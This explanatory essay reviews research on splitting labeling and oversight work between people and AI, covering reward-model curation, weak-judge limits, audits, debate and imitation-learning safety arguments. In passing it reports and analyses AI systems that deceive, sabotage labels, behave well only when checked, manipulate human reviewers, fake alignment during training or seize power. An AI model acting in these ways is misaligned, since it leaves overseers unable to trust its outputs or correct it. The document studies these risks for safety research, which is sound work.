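Over-reliance is common when people see an AI's answer before making the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured each effect with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

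| Comparison | Effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI help usually made people more accurate, but when the AI was already better than they were, letting them decide was usually less accurate than using the AI alone. Both patterns appeared in a group of experiments that shared the same design. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73%, and people with AI help 69%. At identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and people with AI help 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average.

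These findings are less discouraging for routing than they look, because in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Routing instead gives people only the items on which they are likely to be better, and lets them answer independently. Only three of the experiments divided parts of the task between people and AI in advance, and their average effect was slightly positive but not significant. The AI systems in the analysis are also old now.

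People can help in ways other than adding correct answers. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to point out mistakes in code. Much of its training used programs in which contractors had hidden subtle bugs, so that the researchers knew what a good review should find. Human reviewers with a median of five years' Python experience spent about 50 minutes on each review but caught far fewer of the hidden bugs than CriticGPT did.

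Other reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They found more problems than people working alone but no more than CriticGPT alone. They did remove some of the trivial complaints and nonexistent bugs in its comments, and at a given rate of false alarms, their reviews were more thorough than CriticGPT's. McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on the resulting labels, so we don't know how much this improvement would help training.

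CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data that a person had rated "flawless". When second reviewers read its objection to one of these answers, they agreed 24% of the time that the answer had a substantial problem. Second reviewers who saw no objections gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, since the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had already picked out. Still, it shows that an assistant can direct people to mistakes they would otherwise miss.

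Extra time does not always correct over-reliance. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew the AI was usually but not always right. In the first study, 192 people scored 55% on their own and 71% after talking to the AI, significantly below the AI's 75%. Reading arguments for both answers first made people more accurate where the AI was wrong, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

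In the second study, 106 people read the AI's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. They scored about 74%, whether or not the AI also suggested what to look up. Their research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and scored 73%. Two of these ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answer. The group was small, but its results suggest that people who form an independent view are nearly as accurate without the AI's answer.

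The order of events may explain why quotations helped in the DeepMind study but research did not help here. The DeepMind raters saw evidence without a verdict, whereas these participants already had an answer in mind and could treat anything that fitted it as confirmation. The studies also differ in other ways, so this explanation needs a direct test.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI had outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. On the factual questions, participants who talked to the AI longer did worse. The successful participants may simply have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the AI when they didn't. This is a sensible way to divide the questions, but it stops working once the AI knows everything the person knows.

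### Whether the human share should fall to zero

If accuracy were all that mattered, people would stop rating a type of item once AI could rate it as accurately as they did. An AI reviewer that scored 71.3% on the DeepMind study's 280 difficult sentences, instead of 60.5%, would reach 89.3% overall alone, and the original raters would add nothing. Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model, so current AI reviewers may have passed this point. Better human raters would restore some of the gain, as the practiced ones did, but people can't keep improving as fast as AI systems do.

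It will also become harder to tell when people have stopped helping, because the answer key for these sentences came from trained human raters. Once an AI reviewer is more accurate than those raters, a study of this kind will count some of the AI's correct verdicts as mistakes.

*Human-AI Complementarity* gives three kinds of reason to expect that people will remain necessary: capabilities, values and trust. The first is that AI reviewers may keep particular weaknesses even when they are better on average. A model in training might learn to exploit these weaknesses, and a human reviewer with different ones would be harder to fool. None of the studies above measured this benefit, because nobody had trained a model against their reviewers. The argument is reasonable but depends on facts that may change as AI systems improve.

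Trust is a reason to keep human reviewers even if they are less accurate than AI. An AI reviewer might deliberately give false labels. People can do that too, but institutions have long experience of guarding against dishonest people and very little with dishonest AI systems. However, human checks help only if people can recognize the sabotage, and the 42% score on the office transcripts is discouraging.

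A different argument rests on values. The researchers wrote that people are by definition more accurate on items that depend on human preferences. Values also change, and an AI system is unlikely to work out what people want in a completely new situation without asking them.

In an online exchange with the researchers, a critic disputed the idea that people's answers are always accurate by definition, since two contradictory answers would then both be right. People answer the same question differently depending on how it is framed and what they have been reading, and they sometimes reject their own answers on reflection. The critic wanted AI systems to learn an account of human values that allows for this inconsistency, rather than rely on ever more careful human judgments.

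The critic further argued that a committee of people reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, so a sufficiently capable AI could predict its response. Before an important decision, the AI could use that prediction as feedback. If the prediction is accurate, the real committee wouldn't need to meet. A real meeting might even be worse, because someone could manipulate the people in the room.

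The researchers conceded that "accuracy" may have been a misleading word. They meant that information about human values comes from people, however hard it is to get. Their main reply was that someone must test whether the predictor is accurate, which requires some human input. They accepted that people could do less once the predictor had passed such a test. Some checking would have to continue, because values change and an AI system might behave differently after the test.

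This reply establishes a need for people as checkers, but it leaves out another role they can have. A human judgment can provide evidence about the right answer, or it can settle the question itself. A rater who checks whether phosphorus feeds algae provides evidence. The answer doesn't depend on the rater, so a more accurate reviewer can take over the job. But even a perfect forecast can't replace an election, because the winner's right to govern comes from the votes. Similarly, a surgeon who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation still needs the patient's consent.

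The critic is right that an accurate predictor makes the committee unnecessary, except for checks, if the committee only provides evidence. But no prediction can replace a committee that has the authority to decide. The disagreement is therefore about whether it matters who makes a decision or only what the decision is. Anyone who thinks it matters who decides has a reason to keep people involved even if they are no more accurate than AI. Manipulation is still a problem on this view, since a decision has little authority if people reached it because an AI misled them.

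Most labels in feedback-based training mainly provide evidence, for example about whether a program works or a claim is true. It is more plausible that people should settle questions such as when a model should refuse a request, or whose preferences should prevail when reviewers disagree. Developers can answer many of these questions in written rules, so they need far fewer human decisions than there are labels.

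Checking an accurate predictor doesn't require a fixed share of human labels either. If its predictions match the real committee's decisions in all 300 randomly chosen cases, we can be 95% confident that it is wrong in no more than about 1% of such cases. This holds whether the AI makes a hundred thousand decisions or a billion, so the share of human labels could fall almost to zero while their number stayed the same. But a random sample of 300 may miss rare but important cases, and a predictor that can detect when it is being checked might be accurate only then.

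## How to divide a labeling budget between people and AI

Random human checks can show whether an AI reviewer is accurate and which way its labels are biased, so a developer can label mostly with AI and use the checks to correct the result. How many checks to buy depends on what the labels are for. In the simplest case, estimating an average, the developer can calculate the number exactly.

### Correcting an average

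Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's answers are acceptable. An AI reviewer marks N answers, giving 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. A person and the AI reviewer then both mark a separate random sample of n answers. The estimate is

average AI mark on the N answers + average of (human mark − AI mark) on the n answers

If the AI reviewer is too generous by 5 percentage points, the second term will be about −5 points, which removes the bias. But the second term comes from a small sample, so it adds random error. The variance of the estimate, meaning its average squared error, is

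a/N + b/n

where a is the variance of the AI marks and b is the variance of the difference between human and AI marks. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference.

An extra dollar reduces the variance by a / (N² · AI cost) if it buys AI marks and by b / (n² · human cost) if it buys human ones. The best split makes these two amounts equal, which gives

n/N = √( (b/a) · (AI cost / human cost) )

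If a human check costs 100 times as much as an AI mark and b is a quarter of a, then n/N is 5%. For example, b is a quarter of a when half the answers are acceptable and the person and the AI disagree on about 6% of them, equally often in each direction. With human checks at $1 and AI marks at one cent, $1,000 buys the following:

| Spending | AI marks | Human checks | Typical random error | Bias relative to people |
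|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 100,000 | 0 | 0.16 points | unknown |
| People only | 0 | 1,000 | 1.6 points | none |
| Best mix | 16,667 | 833 | 0.95 points | none |

In the best mix, people check few answers but receive 83% of the money. If AI marks became a hundred times cheaper, n/N would fall to 0.5%, but people's share of the money would rise to 98%, because nearly all the remaining error would come from the human sample. A more accurate AI reviewer reduces both n/N and people's share of the money. If it disagreed with people on only 1% of answers, n/N would be 2% and people would receive 67% of the money. A forecast that the "human share" will shrink is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies labels or spending.

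The ratio does not have to match the formula exactly. In the example, tripling n/N at the same total cost raises the typical error by only 9%. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which derives a similar square-root rule, used expensive labels for 5% of its items when about 17% would have minimized the variance. It still ranked AI systems with 94% accuracy, at a fourteenth of the cost of using expensive labels for every item. The best ratio is higher when a developer can reuse the same human checks to correct the scores of several models.

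Checking a random sample of items is not always most efficient. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) gives rules for deciding which items to send to the more expensive rater while keeping the estimate unbiased. These rules save the most when some items are much harder than others.

The formula leaves out a lot that matters for alignment. If an AI reviewer overrates some answers and underrates others equally often, it has no average bias, but a model trained on its labels can still learn to produce the overrated answers. Rare, severe errors also barely affect an average. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, 833 random checks have only an 8% chance of including one.

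Errors that people share with the AI are worse still, because they make b smaller. When the same wrong answer fools both, their marks agree, so the AI looks accurate and the formula gives a lower number of human checks. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a related problem with correcting an AI judge's preference for long answers. The correction helped when the reference labels did not favor length, but it hurt on a set of summaries whose human scores rose strongly with length. The longer summaries may have been better, or people may have shared the AI's bias, and the scores alone can't show which.

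### How much a weak judge can save

The AI reviewer in the example was much more accurate than the model it marked. Developers often can't get such a reviewer for their newest model. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, studied the case where each output is either right or wrong and an AI judge marks it as one or the other. They proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model, no unbiased method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited AI marks.

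The correlation ρ between the AI judge's marks and the true scores limits how many true labels the AI can replace. With unlimited AI marks, the best method needs 1 − ρ² times as many true labels as it would without the AI. In the earlier example ρ is 0.875, so the AI can replace up to 77% of the true labels.

Now suppose the model's answers and the judge's marks are each right 90% of the time. The judge is most informative if all its mistakes are rejections of right answers. Even in this best case, half of its rejections are false alarms, and the saving is only 44%.

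In experiments on a knowledge test and a conversation test, Dorner and colleagues rarely found savings of more than half, and only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. A weaker version of the theorem covers judges that give graded scores, but not methods that accept some bias in return for less random error.

Using a weak judge without any true labels can reverse a ranking of models. This would happen if, on two-option questions, every model got right everything the judge got right, plus some more. The judge would mark the extra right answers wrong, so the best model would receive the lowest score. When Dorner and colleagues used a model with 79% accuracy to rank ten leading models, the order changed a great deal but was not fully reversed.

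The theorem implies that a developer will need many reliable labels to measure how good its strongest model is, because no AI judge will be clearly better than that model. This applies to measuring a model rather than training one, so it doesn't mean people must supply half of all training labels. Goel and colleagues found that models can learn to outperform the weaker systems that labeled their training data.

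### Paying for choices as well as answers

People can also choose between two AI labels instead of giving a full answer. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) works out how to split a budget between true labels and these cheaper choices. Its method first uses a small batch of items with true labels to estimate how informative each kind of purchase would be for each kind of item. It then sets the probability that each new item receives a true label, a choice or neither, to minimize the variance of the final estimate within the budget. To keep this selection from biasing the estimate, the method gives more weight to items that were unlikely to receive a true label.

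Some true labels are always necessary if they contain information that the choices lack. Suppose two AI systems rate the politeness of a request as 10 and 14 on a 25-point scale, and a person says 14 is closer. The true score could still be 13 or 22. Dong and colleagues prove that the variance grows without limit as the share of true labels approaches zero.

Choices are worth including if they are cheap enough for the information they add. For example, suppose a true label adds five times as much information as a choice. In the version that ignores differences between items, the best plan then includes some choices whenever a true label costs more than five times as much as a choice.

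Dong and colleagues tested the method by estimating how hedging words such as "maybe" relate to politeness in 5,512 online requests, each with a politeness score averaged from five people. At the same budget, their method gave narrower margins of error than buying only true labels, and the margins contained the right value about 90% of the time, as intended. But the researchers calculated the choices from the human scores instead of asking people to choose, and real choices would contain mistakes. Like the simple formula, the method estimates a statistic and has not been used to train an AI model.

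### Choosing which items people label

In training, the best items for people to label are those where a human label would most improve the reward model. One way to find them is to predict how different mixtures of human and AI labels would affect it. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, built a system called HyPER to do this. They first collected MultiPref, a dataset of more than 10,000 comparisons with both human and GPT-4 labels. They then trained reward models on different mixtures of the two and scored each on RewardBench, a public test of reward models.

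A quadratic regression predicted these scores from the number of human-labeled items of different kinds, such as those with long prompts or two very similar answers. HyPER could then compare many other mixtures without training a reward model on each, and choose the one with the highest predicted score.

On MultiPref, a mixture with about 37% human labels did better than human labels alone, according to Miranda's blog post *Hybrid preferences* (2024). The selected mixtures beat using only one kind of label by 7–13% on RewardBench. They also did well on datasets not used to fit the regression. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate complexity or moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need a person, while very complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for AI.

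When Miranda and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of several answers on other tests, the gain was only 2–3%. Some drop from the RewardBench gain is unsurprising, because HyPER chooses mixtures for their RewardBench scores. HyPER also needs both human and AI labels on thousands of items before it can save anything, so it suits a developer who will reuse the regression many times.

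Another approach looks for AI labels that are probably wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to find them. The procedure is:

1. GPT-4o labels every comparison, following a description of the task and some criteria.
2. A reward model trains on these labels. For each pair, the researchers subtract the score of the answer GPT-4o rejected from the score of the one it chose.
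3. They sort the pairs by this difference. A large positive difference means that the label fits the general pattern in GPT-4o's labels. A small or negative one means that the reward model doubts a label it was trained on.
4. Sharp bends in the sorted curve mark off the trustworthy labels and the doubtful ones. The system reverses the most strongly contradicted labels automatically, and people label the next most doubtful group.
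5. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the more trustworthy AI labels, and the process repeats. Each human label usually appears four times in the training data so that the AI labels don't drown it out.

The researchers ran this on a quarter of each dataset, with people labeling 4% of that quarter in each round. The final reward model then labeled the whole dataset. On HH-RLHF, the crowd-worker comparisons described earlier, human labels on 6% of the data raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On a set of Reddit summaries, labels on 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%.

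Both the human labels and the way the system used them were necessary. In a test that began with the weaker GPT-4o mini, accuracy on HH-RLHF was still about 76% after five rounds without human labels. Adding human labels did not improve accuracy when the system neither repeated them nor removed doubtful AI labels. With human labels and both of these steps, accuracy reached 87.7%.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues also trained models on the finished labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with those of a model that had only imitated examples. These are the shares of comparisons that the trained models won:

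| Labels used in training | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labeling random items | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labeling selected items | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels as originally collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human labels after automatic correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The last row shows a problem with the headline result. The original human labels contained many mistakes, so the researchers trained a reward model on all of them and reversed every label it disagreed with. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summaries. The researchers then used the corrected labels both as the right answers and as the "human" labels that the system bought.

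So it took all of the human labels to produce the standard for a method that needs 6–7% of them. The correction also made the purchased labels unusually consistent, because they followed a pattern that one reward model had already learned. Real people would probably give noisier answers, especially on the difficult items that the method selects. The experiment is good evidence that choosing items carefully beats choosing them at random, but weaker evidence that 6–7% would be enough in practice.

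The method could also miss a consistent bias. If GPT-4o always preferred confident answers, the reward model would learn this preference and the biased labels would look trustworthy. People check a few of the labels that fit the pattern best, but these checks cover less than 0.1% of the data, or about 160 comparisons in HH-RLHF.

### Using human labels to guide AI labels

Human labels can also serve as examples for an AI reviewer to follow, so each one influences many AI labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used them this way in *Skywork-Reward-V2* to clean up 40 million comparisons from public datasets. Language models had written prompts or answers in more than 99% of these comparisons, and AI systems had also supplied many of the original labels.

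In the first stage, language models wrote notes on each comparison, covering how controversial it was, what a user would want from a good answer, and how to judge that pair. Human reviewers then used these notes to label a small set of comparisons. They could use search engines and AI assistants and have code run, but they had to make the final decision themselves.

The researchers trained a reward model on AI labels and tested it on the human-labeled pairs. For each pair it got wrong or predicted with low confidence, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the pool. Several language models labeled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labeled pairs as examples in the prompt. They repeated this process eight times and accumulated about a million comparisons.

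The second stage used no new human labels. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's existing label, the pair needed no further AI review. Otherwise, language models relabeled it with human examples in the prompt. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified labels, provided another check. About 5 million pairs passed the checks without new labeling. In total, 26 million of the 40 million pairs remained.

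An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on these pairs averaged 85.8 on seven public tests. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. Adding rejected pairs to the training data with their labels reversed raised the new model's average to 88.6, probably because many of their original labels were backwards.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues also repeated the first stage without human guidance. The scores below are averages over public tests, using an earlier version of the data:

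| Training data | At the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI and reward models only | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, with rejected labels reversed and added | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage brought almost no improvement, while 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. This fits the finding that a few good labels can be more useful than many cheap ones, though here the good human labels also improved the cheap AI labels.

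People's labels improved the reward model much more when they had better tools. In a single round, the gain was 0.4 points when people saw only the conversation and the two answers, 1.1 points when they also had the AI-written notes, and 3.2 points when they had search engines and AI assistants as well. The three sets of comparisons they labeled already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may be due to chance, but the 3.2-point gain is much too large for that. The human contribution in this system therefore depends on good tools, and it would be a mistake to expect the same benefit from hurried, unassisted reviewers.

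### What each system counts as correct

HyPER needed 37% human labels, RLTHF 6–7% and Skywork-Reward-V2 less than 2% of its final data. These figures can't be ranked against each other, because each system had a different standard of success:

| System | What counts as correct | A mistake it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| HyPER | A high score on RewardBench | Anything RewardBench does not test |
| RLTHF | Human labels, with 20–25% reversed by a reward model | A bias shared by most of the original reviewers |
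| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Labels from people with tools during curation, and public tests at the end | A bias in the tools that people failed to notice |

RewardBench is an unreliable target. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on newer tests sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same. A developer using HyPER could have it optimize for a better test instead.

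RLTHF's standard is riskier for safety. Suppose most reviewers prefer a persuasive wrong answer. A reward model trained on all their labels will usually learn the same preference, so the automatic correction may reverse the few labels that were right. The system could then match the labels counted as correct almost perfectly, with very little human work, and still train a model to mislead people.

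Skywork-Reward-V2 is the only one of the three that tried to improve the human judgments. Reviewers had to look up facts and have code run, which can expose errors that an unaided reader would miss. In a later check, people agreed with 86% of the labels the second stage kept and 92% of those it reversed. But people with AI assistants may repeat the assistants' mistakes, as the experiments on over-reliance showed. The paper does not compare its human labels with an independent answer key, so it's hard to say how often this happened.

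A developer can test for this problem at modest cost by having experts investigate a few hundred items without seeing any AI verdict, then comparing their conclusions with the ordinary human labels. If the ordinary labels are often wrong in the same direction, matching them is the wrong goal for an AI reviewer.

### Labels, rules, rubrics or audits

People can also spend their time on other stages of training, such as improving the rules that AI labelers follow. An hour of labeling produces judgments on perhaps a few dozen answers, while an hour spent revising a rule can change every AI label that depends on it, for better or worse. In Anthropic's experiment with ethical advice, most of the benefit came from rewriting the answers to fit the constitution.

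Looking at where people and the AI disagree should help a developer divide the budget. If most disagreements concern one kind of request, such as medical questions that the AI refuses too often, a clearer rule could fix them all. If they are scattered and hard to describe, more human labels would be better. If they reflect differences in people's values, someone has to decide on a rule.

Rubrics are a compromise between general rules and individual labels. A person who spends ten minutes writing a checklist for one prompt can influence the score of every answer to it. If the model produces 1,000 answers to that prompt during training, the checklist takes 0.6 seconds of human time per answer. A rubric also stays useful as the model changes, whereas a label on an early answer is less informative about later ones. The main risk is that the model learns to satisfy the checklist without giving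 a good answer.

A language model can draft the rubric for people to edit. The notes in Skywork-Reward-V2 included AI-written guidelines for judging each pair, much like a rubric. People who reviewed 500 of these guidelines rated them 4.03 out of 5 on average. Editing such drafts is probably faster than writing new ones, but a reviewer who starts from an AI's list may not notice what it left out.

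Audits check the results of the other stages. A random audit measures how often labels are wrong, including labels that no automatic system flagged, but it is a poor way to find rare, severe errors. If one item in 10,000 contains a severe error, a reviewer must check about 30,000 random items for a 95% chance of seeing one. If an AI monitor can narrow the search to the most suspicious 1% of items without losing any of the severe errors, about 300 checks are enough. If the monitor overlooks those errors, the targeted audit will miss them too, so a developer also needs some random checks.

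In theory, debate could make targeted audits far more efficient. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers tasks that a person could in principle complete through a very long series of small judgments. One AI carries out the whole procedure and records the result of each step. A second AI flags a step as wrong, and a person judges only that step. If one step in 10,000 is wrong, ten random checks have a 0.1% chance of finding it, but if the second AI can locate the error, one human judgment is enough.

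One proof shows that the number of human judgments in a debate need not grow with the length of the procedure, and that the honest AI needs only a manageable amount of computation, even if its opponent has far more. This result applies to a single debate, so a training run with many debates would still need many human judgments unless people judged only a sample of them.

The assumptions are demanding. The task must break down into steps that people can judge reliably, and the honest AI must be able to carry out the procedure. If human judgments are partly random, small changes in their probabilities must not change the final answer too much, and the debate requires more judgments when the answer is more sensitive to those changes. Training must also produce debaters that play the game well. In practice, an honest AI might suspect that a long argument is wrong but be unable to find the faulty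 step. If people consistently misjudge a certain kind of step, pointing it out will not help.

There is little public evidence about how developers divide human time between these stages, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues are unusually open about theirs. Fewer than 20 reviewers worked for about nine months and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. If they kept that rate throughout, they produced roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels for less than $85,000, not counting unpaid labeling by the authors. Each label took between ten seconds and five minutes, far less than the hour or more a careful review of difficult work might need.

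The largest developers disclose much less. Anthropic's greater use of its constitution suggests that written rules now play a larger role in training, but the company has not published how many hours people spend on those rules, on labels or on audits. No developer appears to have published an experiment that spends the same number of human hours at each stage and compares the resulting models.

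## The argument that human selection prevents unprecedented harm

Random audits can estimate how often a known kind of error occurs, but they give no warning of a harm that has never happened, because there are no past cases to label. Human selection might fill this gap. If a person has to choose or approve whatever an AI system does for the first time, perhaps the system can't cause a new kind of disaster unless the person chooses it too.

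The argument has four premises:

1. People would not knowingly choose a catastrophe.
2. A person chooses every action that would cause an event of a new kind.
3. The person recognizes what the action leads to.
4. The trained system stays within what people have chosen.

If all four are true, the system won't cause an unprecedented catastrophe. The first is true of nearly everyone, but only because it includes the word "knowingly", which makes it depend on the third. In the 1930s, manufacturers began filling refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons, which were less toxic than the gases they replaced. People chose every step, but scientists didn't work out until the 1970s that these chemicals could damage the ozone layer.

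Researchers have developed three versions of the idea. An AI system can imitate people, it can defer to a person when it is unsure, or it can act while a person watches and blocks anything dangerous. The versions rely on the premises to different degrees:

| Premise | Imitation | Deferral | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| People don't knowingly choose catastrophe | Must hold even for people with unheard-of power | Must hold for the person the system asks | Must hold for the person watching |
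| A person chooses every first | Replaced by a prediction of what people would choose | Follows from a theorem, with high probability | Holds only while a person is watching |
| The person recognizes the outcome | Matters for actions people think of themselves | Matters for actions the person thinks of | Must hold for anything the AI attempts |
| The system stays within those choices | Carries most of the weight | Follows from the same theorem | Must hold for whatever replaces the person |

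### Imitating people

An imitation learner predicts what a person would do and then does it. A base policy trained only on human text is roughly one. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that even a very advanced imitation learner would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An AI system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person. Training pushes the system towards being indistinguishable from people, so they think anyone who predicts such an outcome needs a very careful argument.

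Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments of this sort, most of which describe how some part of a good imitator might come to pursue aims of its own. David Krueger argues in one of them that "achieve this goal in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve it as a person would", so a learner that prefers simple explanations might settle on the former. The best way to ensure almost any outcome may involve seizing control of everything. Cohen and Hutter reply that the learner has to explain all its data, and people mostly don't act optimally. A rule like "act as a person would, except in these three situations" is more complicated than the same rule without the exceptions. Even people's most thorough work looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure of a result.

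Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a system able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan, which it could use for other purposes. Cohen and Hutter answer that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. Part of an imitator might calculate which emails a person would send to get some computers manufactured, but the computers won't be made unless something sends the emails. In an earlier argument, Yudkowsky suggests that the part of a predictor that directs its attention might find that controlling humanity would improve its predictions. The reply is that this part's decisions have only ever affected the computation it belongs to, so the simplest account of their effects covers only that computation and gives the part no reason to seek influence outside it.

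In one argument, Gwern Branwen imagines an imitator that continues a story about a superintelligent AI and acts out the ending. Cohen and Hutter point out that a human author can write that the AI takes over but can't supply a plan that would work, so a faithful imitation of the author can't either. In another, Paul Christiano suggests that a predictor might give significant weight to the hypothesis that distant intelligent beings are supplying its data and will one day insert a harmful "mistake". Cohen and Hutter reply that a hypothesis without the beings explains the data equally well and is simpler.

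The objection that is probably hardest to dismiss is deceptive alignment, an idea from Hubinger and colleagues. In this scenario, part of the network has its own goal and knows that it is in training. It imitates people so that training leaves it alone, then pursues its goal once the developer deploys the system. Cohen and Hutter give two replies. First, nothing the network observes in training shows that its outputs affect anything after the next update, so it has little reason to believe that they do, as the scheme requires. Second, the network must also contain a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the scheming part only approves that answer, which a constant "yes" would do just as well, so training should gradually remove the scheming part.

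Cohen and Hutter admit that the second reply isn't conclusive and gets harder to defend when the two parts share the same parameters. The first reply seems weaker for language models than for imitators in general, because language models' training text contains many descriptions of how developers train and deploy them. The network would not have to come up with the idea of deployment on its own, though reading about deployment is not the same as planning for it.

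### What people would do with more power

The simple argument has a gap even without these stories. When Grilo (2024) posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum under its original title, Matthew Barnett replied that no human has taken control of humanity because no human has been able to. History therefore provides no data on what people would do with that ability. Barnett agreed that imitation learning is probably safe, but only because imitators are unlikely to become powerful enough to take over, which he considered a poor guarantee in the long run.

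Grilo answered that most people lose interest in more wealth and power beyond a certain point, that they usually gain power gradually, and that many imitators would keep one another in check. Barnett doubted the first point and would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance. They agreed that the vast majority of people would not want human extinction, but Barnett said this was an extrapolation, even if a reasonable one, and not something we have observed.

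Geoffrey Miller raised a different problem in the same thread. Some people do want mass death, he argued, and an AI system could imitate them. Grilo replied that such groups won't be the ones training the most powerful models. But an imitator of the general population copies its rare members too. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would seize power if they could. A perfect imitator would do so in one run out of 10,000, and if 10,000 independent copies each had the opportunity, there would be a 63% chance that at least one took it. A developer who wants a safer system therefore has to choose whom it imitates.

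*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that imitators could become much more powerful than people. Developers train models to imitate almost everyone who has written anything, so a model can draw on more knowledge than any one person has. It can also work faster than a person, search through far more possibilities and write its own software tools. If this is right, an imitator could end up in the position Barnett describes, with powers that none of the people it imitates have ever had.

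An imitator could also copy people's skills better than their caution. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained agents to imitate either a teacher that worked safely or one that ignored safety. In one experiment the agent flew a simulated quadcopter to a given location, and in another a Llama 3.2 language model did customer-relations tasks. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but on new tasks the agents had considerably more trouble matching the safe one.

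The likely reason is that safe behavior depends on the task in a more complicated way. If a quadcopter's destination moves slightly, the shortest route moves slightly too. But if a no-fly zone lies in between, the same small change can switch the best route from one side of the zone to the other. Slutzky and colleagues proved, for a simple control problem with disturbances, that the best controller can change far more sharply from task to task when it has to be safe. Cohen and Hutter discuss much more advanced imitators, which may generalize better. Still, unprecedented situations are by definition unlike the training tasks, so the result bears directly on whether a system stays within what people have chosen.

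All this concerns pure imitation. Developers usually optimize the imitator further, which raises separate problems that Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) examine in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*.

### Asking a mentor

An imitator could ask for help when it is unsure what a person would do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and asks for help with the leftover probability. For example, if it gives two actions probabilities of 50% and 40%, it asks the remaining 10% of the time. The paper proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the person in charge, its probability is limited with the imitator in charge, and that the requests for help rapidly become rarer.

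Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, went further and designed an agent that can outperform the person it asks. The agent considers many world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that would follow from its actions. It gives each one a probability and updates these as it learns. At every step it takes the most probable world-models until they cover more than a fraction β of its belief. It then chooses the policy π that maximizes

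the smallest value of V(π, ν) among the world-models ν in that set

where V is the expected future reward. Cohen and Hutter call the agent pessimistic because it judges each policy by its worst case.

Suppose the agent gives three world-models probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%. A familiar action earns 0.6 under all three, while a new action earns 1 under the first and 0 under the others. An agent that compared averages would choose the new action, which averages 0.9 against 0.6 for the familiar one. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent has to include the second world-model, so it assigns the new action a worst case of 0 and chooses the familiar one.

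An agent this cautious would explore very little by itself, so it can defer to a mentor, who picks the action. The agent randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor according to its current beliefs, then uses them to calculate how well the mentor would do. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

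The main safety theorem concerns any event E that has not happened yet. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, over its whole lifetime, is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w

where w is the probability the agent gave at the start to one particular gloomy world-model. That model is identical to the real world until E happens, after which every reward is zero forever.

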